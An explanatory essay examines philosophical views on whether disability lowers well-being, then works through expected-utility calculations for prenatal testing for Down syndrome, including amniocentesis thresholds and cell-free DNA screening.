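On the bad-difference view, a disability tends to make a life go worse even in a society that accommodates it and does not discriminate. According to *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Peter Singer holds that disabled people's lives are typically worse than other people's. In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* (2022), Crawley focuses on a more modest version, on which a disability is more likely than not to make a person at least somewhat worse off, leaving aside the effects of discrimination. Some philosophers who reject Singer's view could accept this version.

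The usual argument that disability makes a life worse relies on two doubtful claims, that disability reduces a person's options and that having fewer options makes a life worse. A disability can also create options, such as taking part in the visual language and culture of deaf communities. Losing an option matters little if others serve as well. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman argue that people can reach most of the goods of life in several ways and have more opportunities than they need. A blind man may get as much from music as others get from music and painting together, even if his hearing is no better than theirs.

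McMahan (2005), in *Causing Disabled People to Exist and Causing People to Be Disabled*, replies by considering someone who lacks every ability whose absence counts as a disability. He finds it impossible to believe that her life would be no worse than most, or worse only because of discrimination. Yet he argues that if each disability were neutral, the combination should be neutral too. He concludes that the bad effects of disabilities largely add up, and that a single disability can seem neutral because other abilities compensate for it.

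That conclusion does not follow if a good has several sources. Suppose a woman can get all the aesthetic experience she wants through sight, hearing or touch alone. Losing one or two of these senses would not harm her, but losing all three would be terrible because it would leave her with no aesthetic experience.

Spare abilities are still worth having when the future is uncertain. If each sense has an independent 10% chance of failing later, a person with three senses has a 0.1% chance of losing them all, and a person with two has a 1% chance. If losing them all would lower well-being by 0.5, the expected loss is 0.0005 for the first person and 0.005 for the second. Wasserman and Asch call this added risk a loss of "welfare security". A disability could therefore leave most people no worse off and still slightly reduce expected well-being. This supports the modest version of the bad-difference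 view, but it would not justify a utility as low as 0.8.

### The welfarist account

*Disability: a welfarist approach* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2011) defines a disability as any stable physical or psychological property that significantly lowers a person's well-being in her circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice. The property need not be abnormal. On this definition, asthma and short sight are disabilities, and poor impulse control may be a greater one than a missing arm. A fall in IQ from 160 to 140 counts if it makes someone's life worse, even though 140 is still in the top 2%. For a deaf adult whose plans and friendships depend on being deaf, hearing could be a disability.

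This account counts a condition as a disability only if it lowers well-being, so disability is bad by definition, but one must still find out whether deafness or paraplegia lowers well-being. Savulescu and Kahane think that most conditions ordinarily called disabilities do so in present circumstances. They make an exception for achondroplasia, a common cause of dwarfism, which they doubt does much to reduce quality of life apart from the effects of prejudice.

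Subtracting the effects of prejudice requires a moral judgement. Savulescu and Kahane point out that many social arrangements suit hearing people without being unjust to deaf people. Suppose a wheelchair user's well-being is 0.7, and would be 0.9 if local offices had lifts and 1 if she could walk. Her disability lowers her well-being by 0.1 if the lack of lifts results from prejudice, and by 0.3 if it does not. Two analysts could agree on every fact about her life and still assign different utilities, because they disagree about what employers owe her.

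### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

Hedonism, one of the three kinds of theory into which philosophers usually divide accounts of well-being, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant rather than unpleasant experiences. People know a good deal about their own experiences, so their reports are strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found strong support for the claim that most disabled people have good lives. But most studies found somewhat lower average well-being than among non-disabled people, and discrimination did not seem to explain the whole difference. If hedonism is correct, this is some evidence for a modest bad-difference view, though none of these studies took place in a society free of discrimination. On the welfarist account, the same condition would be a disability only for the people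 it made less happy.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic and comes to care about wheelchair basketball may end up with as many fulfilled desires as before. If her old wish to cycle still counts, she has lost something. The mere-difference view is easier to defend for someone paraplegic from birth, who may never have had that wish. The welfarist account could likewise count paraplegia as a disability for one of them and not for the other. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. To apply their view, we would have to know whether an informed person would mind being paraplegic, which is itself in dispute.

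Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want them. On these theories, whether a disability makes a life go worse depends largely on how broadly the list describes each good. Martha Nussbaum's early lists included the exercise of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. Since about 2000 she has required only "being able to use the senses", in any combination. The philosopher Dan Brock thinks that serious disabilities restrict valuable activities and self-determination even for people who are happy. Stephen Campbell and two colleagues answer that prominent impairments are compatible with happiness, achievement, knowledge and good relationships. However, expected utility also depends on how likely people with these impairments are to attain those goods.

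The choice of theory also affects how one counts adaptation. Getting used to pain improves a life according to hedonism, but according to an objective list theory it does so only if the list includes pleasure or the absence of pain. Learning a new skill can improve a life on all three theories.

### One category for many conditions

Campbell and Stramondo argue in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017) that most disabilities are neutral in one sense, but that no simple generalisation holds in other important senses. Disabilities include blindness, which need not involve pain; Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gets steadily worse and shortens life; schizophrenia; and chronic pain. Even the same condition affects people differently depending on when it began, how severe it is, what they care about and how much help they have.

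Suppose that having a disability is bad for 40% of people, good for 40% and neutral for 20%. It would then be false that a disability is likely to be bad for someone, and equally false that it is likely to be good or neutral. There would still be an average effect. If the first group loses 0.2 and the second gains 0.1, the average is

0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.04

An official planning for a whole population might use that figure, but a doctor who knows her patient's condition and circumstances should use a figure for people who share them.

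Two treatments can also have the same average outcome when only one carries a small chance of disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two life-saving procedures with different side effects. One moderately restricts the movement of a limb in every patient. The other leaves 98% of patients unharmed and 2% with total paralysis and severe chronic pain. If the restricted movement is a loss of 0.02 and the paralysis with pain is a loss of 1, both procedures have an expected loss of 0.02. A patient who follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule and weights a probability p as p² would put the loss from the second procedure at 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, and so prefer the first.

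### Intellectual disability

It may be easier to generalise about narrower groups. In *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being*, Gould (2020) disputes Campbell and Stramondo's conclusion for intellectual disability, which he believes does tend to make a life go worse.

The point about spare abilities is weaker for severe intellectual disability. A blind person can go to a concert instead of a gallery, but there is no obvious substitute for understanding, remembering and planning, which people use in pursuing almost any good. McMahan also believes that having and using certain psychological capacities is good in itself, though he does not defend this claim in the article. If he is right, a severe intellectual disability lowers well-being even with excellent care.

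A hedonist could reject the case against the mere-difference view, because a woman with a severe intellectual disability may enjoy her days as much as anyone. Many objective lists include affection and play as well as knowledge. The case is therefore strongest for profound intellectual disability, and on theories that give a lot of weight to knowledge and autonomy. It is much less clear for someone with a mild intellectual disability who has friends, interests and a job.

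Profound disability from birth also makes it harder to say what a low utility means. Savulescu and Kahane discuss Ashley, an American girl born with a severe brain impairment, who would remain at the developmental level of a three-month-old. They suggest that if she could not have existed without the impairment, it may not be a misfortune for her, although her life will contain less well-being than most. Assigning her life a low utility would then compare it with other people's lives, without implying that she has lost anything.

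### When contentment counts as evidence

People who doubt disabled people's reports that their lives go well often appeal to adaptive preferences. Jon Elster introduced the idea with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. On one definition, a preference is adaptive if a person forms it without reflection because the alternative is out of reach. On another, it is adaptive if it favours an inferior option.

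Barnes argues effectively that anyone who uses the second definition to dismiss a deaf woman's testimony must already know that being deaf is inferior, which is the point in dispute. The first definition avoids this problem but applies to many other people. People who emigrate, marry or have children also adjust their goals to fit their new lives, and few of us dismiss what they say about how those lives are going. Most hearing people formed their preference for hearing without ever having been deaf.

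Barnes also argues from past mistakes. In the 1950s most people ignored what gay people said about their own lives, and in the 1980s many ignored what transgender people said. These errors did serious harm, so although she does not claim that the disability rights movement is infallible, she thinks one needs very good reasons to conclude that it is systematically mistaken. Disabled people also disagree with each other, since some say their disability has made their lives worse. Taking all of them at their word supports Campbell and Stramondo's view better than it supports any single verdict about disability.

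Some testimony describes what people do rather than how they feel. At 42, Connie Panzarino was mostly paralysed, and assistants had to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled and made art with her mouth. Adaptive preferences cannot explain away these achievements. The achievements show that her life contained a great deal of good, but not how it compared with the life she would have had without her disability.

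Being glad about one's life with a disability does not show whether it has gone better than it would have without one. McMahan observes that the parents of a disabled child can rationally be glad they had him, because they love him, even if their own lives have gone worse than they would have with another child. Similarly, a woman might be glad that she is deaf because she met her husband at a deaf school, whether or not deafness has made her life better.

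### Whether it would be permissible to cause disability

Several philosophers argue that if disability were a mere difference, causing it would be as acceptable as curing it. Almost everyone thinks causing disability is less acceptable than curing it, so these philosophers conclude that disability is not a mere difference.

Barnes has three replies for the case of an adult. Disabling someone without her consent interferes with her life, she may turn out to dislike being disabled, and she will have transition costs, meaning the pain and disruption of adjusting. Suppose a woman with 40 years to live has a well-being of 1 per year, falls to 0.5 for three years after an injury and then returns to 1. Her total is 38.5 instead of 40, so the injury harmed her, even though being disabled does not lower her well-being once she has adjusted. A man with the same impairment from birth would have the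 full 40, so a utility based on the injured woman's average, 38.5 ÷ 40 or about 0.96, would be too low for him.

It is harder to explain why prenatal injury is wrong. McMahan points out that a child disabled from birth has no earlier goals to give up, and that a foetus has no autonomy to violate. Surgery that benefits a foetus does not violate the bodily integrity of the person it will become, so he thinks an act can violate that integrity only if the later person would have reason to object to it, in particular because it is harmful. If disability is not a harm, he sees no remaining objection to disabling a foetus, unless it already has the rights of a person.

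Barnes agrees that knowingly causing a foetus to become disabled is wrong, and has denied since *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) that her view implies otherwise. To explain why it is wrong, she can appeal to the prejudice the child would face, and she thinks parents who act for frivolous or careless reasons do wrong. She also objects to her critics' examples. Singer claims that pregnant women would not need folic acid if disability were a mere difference, but folic acid also prevents defects that kill babies. Kahane and Savulescu cite thalidomide, but about 40% of the babies born with its effects died within a year.

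Appealing to the deaths does not answer another of Kahane and Savulescu's examples, in which a mother in a society without prejudice decides, after careful thought, to take a drug that would make her child deaf and blind. If this still seems wrong, the most likely explanation is that the child will be worse off. Barnes suspects that this intuition reflects the belief that disability is bad, and if so, it does not independently support that belief. Kahane and Savulescu reply that philosophers regularly test theories against intuitions that the theories' defenders do not share. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, also find Barnes's grounds for objecting to causing disability insufficient.

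The example is a difficulty for the mere-difference view, though it combines two disabilities, each of which would make the other harder to compensate for. Intuitions about deafness alone vary more. McMahan notes that some people would accept a deaf couple altering a foetus so that the child would be deaf, but that almost all of these people deny that deafness is a disability. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some well-being is lost, and an expected-utility calculation also requires the size of the loss.

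### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

To support her claim that non-disabled people have a poor grasp of what being disabled is like, Barnes cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul's own argument is about rational choice. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what she cares about. If the utility of an outcome depends on what living through it would be like for her, she cannot assign that utility beforehand. A woman deaf from birth may know the probability that an implant will work, but not what hearing would be like for her. Similarly, a hearing man does not know what being deaf from birth would be like for him.

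She could ask people who have had the implant. Paul worries that she cannot tell from other people's averages how she would respond herself, and that relying on them alone would leave her own point of view out of a very personal decision. Paul suggests that she could instead decide whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. Parents choosing for a baby cannot do the same, because he has no view about what he wants to discover, so they have to rely more on evidence from other people.

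The problem is most serious when well-being depends on what a person's experiences feel like. On an objective-list theory, one can know that a deaf person is able to have close friendships without knowing how her life feels to her. One can also know that severe chronic pain would be bad without having experienced it.

A change in values causes a different problem. Suppose a man would give life with paraplegia a utility of 0.7 before an accident and 0.95 some years afterwards, because he has come to care about other things. If both sets of values are reasonable, he cannot work out which number to use by learning more about paraplegia. McMahan describes prospective parents in a similar position. They accept that having a disabled child would probably change their values and that the new values would be equally rational.

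### Lives that cannot be ranked

So far we have assumed that any two lives are either equally good or one is better than the other. A girl born deaf might live one of two lives. In one, she grows up signing, teaches at a deaf school and has many deaf friends. In the other, an operation in infancy gives her hearing, and she becomes a nurse and plays the cello in an amateur orchestra. We might know both lives in detail and judge that neither is better than the other.

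We might conclude that they are equally good. Philosophers test such a conclusion by making one option slightly better. Call the deaf life D and the hearing life H, and let H+ be the hearing life with one extra enjoyable holiday. Three judgements then seem reasonable:

- H+ is better than H.
- Neither D nor H is better than the other.
- H+ is not better than D, since one holiday does not settle a comparison between such different lives.

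If D and H were equally good, anything better than H would also be better than D. H+ is better than H, so H+ would be better than D, which contradicts the third judgement. So D and H are not equally good, and by the second judgement neither is better.

This violates the completeness axiom, which does not allow such pairs. It also means that we cannot represent each life with a single utility. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so however carefully we measure, the numbers we assign to D and H will imply a ranking we have rejected.

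One objection is that one of the lives is better and we do not know which. The test cannot rule this out, because if we knew the lives' values only roughly, a small improvement to one would also fail to settle which was better. The argument requires the judgement that H+ is not better than D, which is a stronger claim than that we cannot tell whether it is. The argument is most convincing when learning more about the two lives would not change that judgement. Broome prefers to say that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that H is better than D. On that view too, no single pair of utilities is definitely correct.

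In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. On her reading, accepting Parfit's related idea of imprecise comparability means rejecting only the assumption that a scale of units can always measure differences in value. Accepting parity also means rejecting the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" cover every comparison.

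Some writers use "incommensurable" for a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes James Griffin's idea of "trumping", in which even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Someone who thought that friendship trumped music could still rank every pair of lives, so her ranking would satisfy completeness but violate continuity.

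Without completeness, a set of utilities can represent the comparison. Let death be 0 and H be 1, and suppose any utility for D between 0.9 and 1.05 is acceptable. If H+ is 1.02, D is better than H+ on some of these utilities and worse on others. A miserable hearing life with a utility of 0.5 is worse than D on all of them. So two lives can be impossible to rank against each other even though each ranks clearly above or below many others.

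Suppose that the operation in infancy carries a risk of death. If the risk is 20%, the operation's expected utility is 0.8, which is below every acceptable utility for D, so the parents should refuse. If the risk is 2%, the operation's expected utility is 0.98, which is higher than some acceptable utilities for D and lower than others. The parents then need some other way to decide, as people do when unsure which moral values are right.

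The test applies to particular lives, and many other pairs of lives will be easy to rank. *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?* concludes that deafness may plausibly be good for some deaf people but not for others. If the girl's family had no deaf friends and the nearest signing school was hundreds of miles away, the hearing life might be clearly better, and a single pair of utilities could represent the comparison.

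## Prenatal testing for Down syndrome as a worked decision

Amniocentesis can show whether a foetus has Down syndrome, but it can also cause a miscarriage. A doctor uses a needle to draw some of the fluid around the foetus, and a laboratory examines the cells in it for an extra chromosome. A woman offered the test has to weigh a small probability of losing the pregnancy against a small probability of having a child with the condition. The decision has only a few possible outcomes, and researchers have asked pregnant women to value each of them.

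### The rule of offering the test at 35

In 1979 a US consensus panel recommended offering prenatal diagnosis to women who would be 35 or older when they gave birth. Doctors later extended the offer to younger women whose screening results put them at a similar risk. *Who should be offered prenatal diagnosis?* (Kuppermann, Goldberg and colleagues, 1999) examined the four reasons behind the age limit and found that none still held.

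According to *Use of age as a threshold for recommending prenatal diagnosis is questioned*, a summary of their argument by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), laboratories were scarce in 1979, but by the late 1990s 268 could do the analysis. The risk had seemed to jump at 35 because older figures grouped ages in five-year bands, while yearly figures showed no sudden jump. The panel had also wanted the tests to save more money than they cost, a standard that most medical care is not expected to meet.

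The remaining reason was that, when the woman was about 35, the test was as likely to cause a miscarriage as the foetus was to have a chromosomal abnormality, at roughly 1 in 200 each. This expected-utility argument leaves out the utilities, because equal probabilities balance only if the two outcomes are equally bad.

### How pregnant women rated the outcomes

Kuppermann and others tested that assumption in a study published in 2000. They asked 534 pregnant women of varied ages and backgrounds, from clinics around San Francisco, to value two outcomes: a miscarriage caused by prenatal testing and the birth of a child with Down syndrome. On average, the women assigned the miscarriage a higher utility, by 0.09 in a time trade-off and 0.11 in a standard gamble. For a woman with 50 years to live, a difference of 0.09 is equivalent to four and a half years of life.

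The medians were lower, at 0.06 and 0.02. At least half of the women therefore saw little or no difference between the outcomes in the standard gamble, and a minority with strong preferences pulled up the average. Kuppermann's team had reported earlier that 83% of women would prefer the miscarriage, but that percentage does not show how strong their preference was. According to AHRQ's *Most women would rather risk a procedure-related miscarriage than have a baby*, women who were eligible for prenatal diagnosis but had turned it down rated the outcomes equally.

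The same team published scores for a wider range of outcomes in 2004, from 584 women at 23 practices. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the mean scores were:

- 0.91 to 0.93 for the birth of a child without a chromosomal condition
- 0.69 to 0.87 for losing the pregnancy, depending on the circumstances
- 0.67 to 0.69 for the birth of a child with Down syndrome

The researchers found no significant relationship between a woman's age and her scores, so age is a poor guide to what she would want.

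Grobman, Dooley and colleagues (2002), in *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, interviewed 186 pregnant women at a university hospital about outcomes that included mild and severe forms of the condition. The mean utility was 0.78 for the birth of a child with mild Down syndrome and 0.65 for the birth of a child with severe Down syndrome. Miscarriage fell between the two at 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the women disagreed widely. Amniocentesis detects the extra chromosome but cannot predict how severely it will affect the child. A woman who would continue the pregnancy in a mild case and end it in a severe one cannot get the information she needs from the test.

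These scores measure the women's preferences among outcomes of the pregnancy, not the child's well-being. The women said how many months of their own lives they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to get one outcome instead of another. Their answers can reflect grief, the work of caring for a child, money, and hopes for a later pregnancy. A miscarriage scores about 0.78 even though no child lives, and the 0.92 for an unaffected birth does not measure that baby's health. Multiplying 60 years of life by 0.68 therefore would not give the child's QALYs. Evidence about the child's life has to come from people with Down syndrome and those who know them, and that evidence has the limitations already described.

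### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs two probabilities and four utilities:

- p is the probability that the foetus has Down syndrome
- m is the added probability of miscarriage from the test
- uN is the woman's utility for the birth of a child without the condition
- uD is her utility for the birth of a child with it
- uM is her utility for a miscarriage caused by the test
- uT is her utility for ending the pregnancy after a positive result

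Assume that the test is always accurate and that she will end the pregnancy if the result is positive. Without the test, her expected utility is

p × uD + (1 − p) × uN

With the test, she has a miscarriage with probability m. Otherwise she learns the result and either ends the pregnancy or has a child without the condition:

m × uM + (1 − m) × [p × uT + (1 − p) × uN]

The two are equal at a threshold probability p*:

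p* = m(uN − uM) ÷ [(1 − m)uT + m·uN − uD]

The numerator is the expected loss from a miscarriage in an unaffected pregnancy. The denominator is mostly the difference in utility between ending an affected pregnancy and continuing it. If the denominator is positive, the test has the higher expected utility when p is above p*.

To illustrate, take a miscarriage risk of 0.5% and utilities within the ranges of the 2004 study: 0.92 for an unaffected birth, 0.78 for either kind of loss and 0.68 for an affected birth. Then

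p* = 0.005 × 0.14 ÷ (0.7761 + 0.0046 − 0.68) = 0.0007 ÷ 0.1007

The threshold is about 0.007, or 1 in 144. If her utility for an affected birth is 0.75 instead of 0.68, the threshold rises to about 1 in 44. If that utility is above 0.78, no probability justifies the test, because she would rather have the child than lose the pregnancy.

The old rule compared p with m directly, which made m the threshold for testing. If a miscarriage, a termination and an affected birth are all equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so no probability below 1 justifies the test. If only a miscarriage and an affected birth are equally bad, the threshold equals m only when a termination is no loss at all (uT = uN). This was the rule's second hidden assumption, and few women who have ended a wanted pregnancy would accept it.

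Van der Meulen, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Use of the disutility ratio in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome*, proposed a simpler question for use in clinics. They counted any pregnancy loss as one unit of distress and asked how many units the birth of a child with Down syndrome would be. If her answer is R, the formula becomes

p* = m ÷ (R − 1 + m)

A woman who answers 2 has a threshold of about 1 in 201 when m is 0.5%. So if a termination counts as a loss, the old rule suits someone who thinks an affected birth is about twice as bad as losing the pregnancy. The illustrative utilities above give an R of 1.7. In a simulation of 50,000 pregnancies, van der Meulen and colleagues found that a screening blood test was of little value to women under 27 and of considerable value to women over 38. For women between those ages, its value depended on R.

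### How much the threshold depends on the scores

The threshold is sensitive because its denominator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. The table fixes the utility of a loss at 0.78 and that of an unaffected birth at 0.92. The difference in utility between a loss and an affected birth comes from Kuppermann's results from 2000.

| Measure of the difference | Difference | Threshold at a 0.5% miscarriage risk |
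|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble, mean | 0.11 | 1 in 158 |
| Time trade-off, mean | 0.09 | 1 in 130 |
| Time trade-off, median | 0.06 | 1 in 87 |
| Standard gamble, median | 0.02 | 1 in 30 |

A woman with a risk of 1 in 100 should have the test according to both means but refuse it according to both medians, although all four figures come from the same women. The threshold depends even more on the utility of a loss. It is about 1 in 10 if both kinds of loss have a utility of 0.69, the bottom of the range in the 2004 study, and an affected birth stays at 0.68. It is about 1 in 760 if both losses have a utility of 0.87, the top of the range.

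No single cut-off can suit women who differ this much. A clinic could put a woman's own answers into the formula, but a change of 0.05 in one of them could reverse the recommendation, and her answers may well vary that much from week to week. The calculation is more useful when her risk is far from the threshold, or when she is sure which outcome she would find worse.

The assumption about termination also excludes some women with good reasons to have the test. Santoli, Dotters-Katz and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines*, note that results can help with pregnancy care, delivery and preparation for the child. Suppose a woman would continue an affected pregnancy, gives an affected birth a utility of 0.80 and thinks knowing in advance would add 0.02. With the other values unchanged, the test is worth having if her risk is above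 about 1 in 29.

### Values inferred from what women did

What people say they would choose may differ from what they do when the choice is real. Gajdos, Garrouste and Geoffard (2016), in *The subjective value of a life with Down syndrome*, therefore worked backwards from the decisions of 28,341 French women who had a screening test between 2003 and 2007. On their model, a woman who accepted amniocentesis at a given risk must have had a threshold below that risk. In the sample, 62.8% of women with a risk of at least 1 in 250 had amniocentesis, compared with 3.2% of the others.

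Their scale sets the loss of a pregnancy at 0 and the birth of a healthy child at 1. The average utility of having a child with Down syndrome was −0.63. The illustrative value of 0.68 used above becomes (0.68 − 0.78) ÷ (0.92 − 0.78) ≈ −0.71 on this scale. A negative number means only that the woman would rather lose the pregnancy than have a child with Down syndrome. Despite the paper's title, it does not mean that the child's life would be worse than no life.

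The French health system paid for amniocentesis if a woman was 38 or older or had a risk above 1 in 250. Gajdos and colleagues calculated that, given the 1% miscarriage risk women were told about, 1 in 250 is the right threshold if having a child with Down syndrome has a utility of about −2.5. They conclude that the policymaker was more inclined than the women to prevent these births, perhaps because women overlooked costs to society or because officials overestimated the burden on families.

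That conclusion depends on whether officials chose the cut-off by this formula, and they may instead have been rationing a costly test. It also depends on the miscarriage risk being 1%. If the true risk was 0.3%, the same cut-off implies a utility of about −0.75, close to the women's own average.

The cost of testing also makes the women's average harder to interpret. Those who did not qualify for reimbursement had to pay about €500 for amniocentesis, and having to pay was associated with a fall of about 50 percentage points in the probability of having it. The model treats €500 as the same sacrifice for everyone, so a woman who could not afford the test looks like one who did not mind the prospect of an affected birth. The data also exclude women who refused screening, who probably minded that prospect less.

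Gajdos and colleagues found support in an earlier study by Seror, who interviewed 78 women. They convert Seror's figures to a value of −0.6 for an affected birth, but they make an arithmetic mistake. On Seror's scale, an affected birth is 0, a miscarriage 0.65 and a healthy birth 1. Setting miscarriage to 0 and keeping a healthy birth at 1 puts an affected birth at −0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about −1.9. The interviews therefore imply a much stronger preference for avoiding an affected birth than the women's decisions do.

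### The risk of miscarriage today

Doctors long told women that amniocentesis caused a miscarriage in 1 in 200 cases. According to NEJM Clinician, that figure dates from a time when doctors had no ultrasound to guide the needle and few had much experience with the procedure.

In *Risk of miscarriage following amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling*, Salomon, Sotiriadis and colleagues (2019) combined 12 controlled studies covering 63,723 amniocenteses. Women who had the procedure lost 0.91% of pregnancies, and the comparison groups lost 0.58%. After weighting the studies, the added risk was 0.30%. But women usually have amniocentesis because something has already raised concern, and these pregnancies may be more likely to miscarry anyway. When Salomon and colleagues used only studies that compared women with similar risks of a chromosomal condition, the added risk fell to 0.12%, with a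 95% interval from −0.05% to 0.30%, so the true figure could be zero.

However, *The Association Between Amniocentesis and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes*, a single-centre retrospective study published in 2026, found significantly more miscarriages after amniocentesis than among women who had a blood test instead. The women were not randomly assigned to the tests, so differences between the groups may explain some of this. In guidance last reviewed in April 2026, Public Health Wales tells women that the added risk of miscarriage is likely to be below 0.5%.

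The next table applies these figures to the two illustrative utilities for an affected birth.

| Added risk of miscarriage | Threshold if uD = 0.68 | Threshold if uD = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (figure given to the French women) | 1 in 72 | 1 in 22 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 144 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.3% | 1 in 239 | 1 in 72 |
| 0.12% | 1 in 596 | 1 in 180 |

When the miscarriage risk is this low, burdens of testing that the formula leaves out begin to matter. Suppose a woman with 50 years to live would give up nine days of life to avoid the needle and the wait for results. That is a loss of about 0.0005 in utility. With a miscarriage risk of 0.12% and a utility of 0.68 for an affected birth, subtracting even this small amount from the expected utility of testing moves her threshold for testing from 1 in 596 to 1 in 150.

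### A blood test before the needle

Since 2011 laboratories have been able to screen for Down syndrome by testing fragments of placental DNA in the pregnant woman's blood. This test, called cell-free DNA screening or non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), carries no risk of miscarriage. Santoli and colleagues give its sensitivity as 98.9% and its specificity as 99.9%, so it misses about 1 in 90 affected pregnancies and gives a false alarm in about 1 in 1,000 unaffected ones.

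In England, the health service offers NIPT as a second step. The UK National Screening Committee's *Update on the evaluative rollout of NIPT in England* (2023) explains that women qualify if an initial screening test puts their chance of having a baby with Down syndrome, or one of two rarer conditions, above 1 in 150. This threshold is unrelated to the 1 in 144 calculated above. Women who qualify can have NIPT, go straight to a diagnostic test or have no more tests. NIPT became an established part of the screening programme on 1 April 2026, after a trial period that began in 2021, according to the update history of the leaflet for these women, *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome* (2026).

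Among 15,000 women who each have a 1 in 150 risk of carrying a foetus with Down syndrome, 100 would be expected to be carrying one. If all 15,000 have NIPT, about 99 of the 100 get a positive result, and so do about 15 of the other 14,900. A woman's risk is then about 87% after a positive result and about 1 in 13,500 after a negative one. The 87% is very close to the 88% found in one large Chinese series, *Analysis of Prenatal Diagnosis and Pregnancy Decisions of 767 Singleton Pregnancies*, in which diagnostic tests confirmed 238 of 271 positive results for Down syndrome.

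Both new probabilities are far from every threshold in the tables. Under the formula, amniocentesis is the worse choice after a negative result for all the utilities tried so far. After a positive result, it is the better choice for almost any woman who would rather end an affected pregnancy than continue it, however slight her preference. A woman therefore no longer needs to know whether her utility for an affected birth is 0.68 or 0.75.

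Starting with NIPT also reduces the number of miscarriages. If all 15,000 women went straight to amniocentesis and the added risk was 0.3%, about 45 would miscarry because of it. If only the 114 with positive NIPT results had amniocentesis, fewer than one would, but about one affected pregnancy would be missed. Even a woman who rated an affected birth at 0, as bad as her own death, would do better to start with NIPT. The main exception is a woman who wants to know about the other chromosomal conditions that amniocentesis can detect and NIPT cannot.

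Santoli and colleagues stress that a positive result needs confirming. Of every 1,000 women in this group with positive results, about 130 would be carrying an unaffected foetus. If all 1,000 ended their pregnancies without a diagnostic test, all 130 unaffected foetuses would be lost. If they had amniocentesis first, even at a miscarriage risk of 0.5%, fewer than one of the 130 would be lost. The case for confirmation is stronger for women with a lower initial risk. At 1 in 700, roughly the average for French women, only about 59% of positive results would be correct.

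### In consultations and health budgets

Bekker, Hewison and Thornton (2004), in *Applying decision analysis to facilitate informed decision making about prenatal diagnosis*, tried out this kind of reasoning with women facing the decision. At a British hospital, 117 of the 132 women invited after a positive screening result took part. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to a routine consultation or one that the doctor or midwife structured as a decision analysis.

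In each group, 81% of the women went on to have a diagnostic test (48 of 59 after decision analysis and 47 of 58 after a routine consultation). With so few women, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The women who had decision analysis made better-informed decisions, had a more realistic idea of their risk and felt less conflict about the choice over time. They did not know more facts than the others, so the benefit probably came from how they used the facts. Their consultations took six minutes longer and did not make them more anxious. Bekker and colleagues say that professionals would need training to use decision analysis well.

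A health service also has to decide whether to pay for the tests. *Cost utility of prenatal diagnosis and the risk-based threshold* (Harris, Washington and colleagues, 2004) used the scores of the 534 San Francisco women to calculate the cost per QALY gained. Compared with no diagnostic testing, amniocentesis cost less than $15,000 per QALY for women of every age and at every level of risk. Because the utilities came from the pregnant women, these QALYs reflect how the women valued the outcomes, not how long or how well any child would live.

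A test with a risk of miscarriage can be worthwhile even for a woman whose baby is almost certainly unaffected, probably because it reassures her. Harris and colleagues found that reassurance mattered more than a woman's feelings about miscarriage. With the illustrative utilities, a 0.5% risk of miscarriage lowers her expected utility by 0.0007. If being told that her baby does not have the condition adds 0.001, equivalent to about 18 days in a life of 50 more years, the test is worth having even when the chance that her baby is affected is close to zero. NIPT now provides most of that reassurance without amniocentesis, so the 2004 figures no longer show what amniocentesis would add.

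Harris and colleagues recommended offering diagnostic tests to all pregnant women. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists now also recommends offering both screening and diagnostic testing to all pregnant women, regardless of age, according to *Implementation of an Enhanced Prenatal Checklist to Increase Rates of Counseling*. The same article cites a survey in which no group of providers offered diagnostic testing to all their patients.

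## Choosing which child will exist

Many women who end a pregnancy after a prenatal test later have another child, and couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can test several embryos before choosing one. In both cases, the alternative to a child with a disability is a different child. A calculation can still assign the two lives different utilities, but the difference does not show that choosing the life with the lower utility harms anyone.

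### Why a worse life may harm nobody

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a lesbian couple in the United States who chose a sperm donor with hereditary deafness so that their baby would be more likely to be deaf. With another donor, they would have had a different child, which challenges the common objection that such choices are unfair to the child. Suppose the deaf child's well-being is 0.90 and the hearing child's would have been 0.95. The difference of 0.05 is not a loss to the deaf child, because his only alternative was not to exist.

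The non-identity problem, as Parfit called it in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, arises whenever a choice affects who is conceived. Delaying conception by a month is enough, because the child would come from a different egg and sperm.

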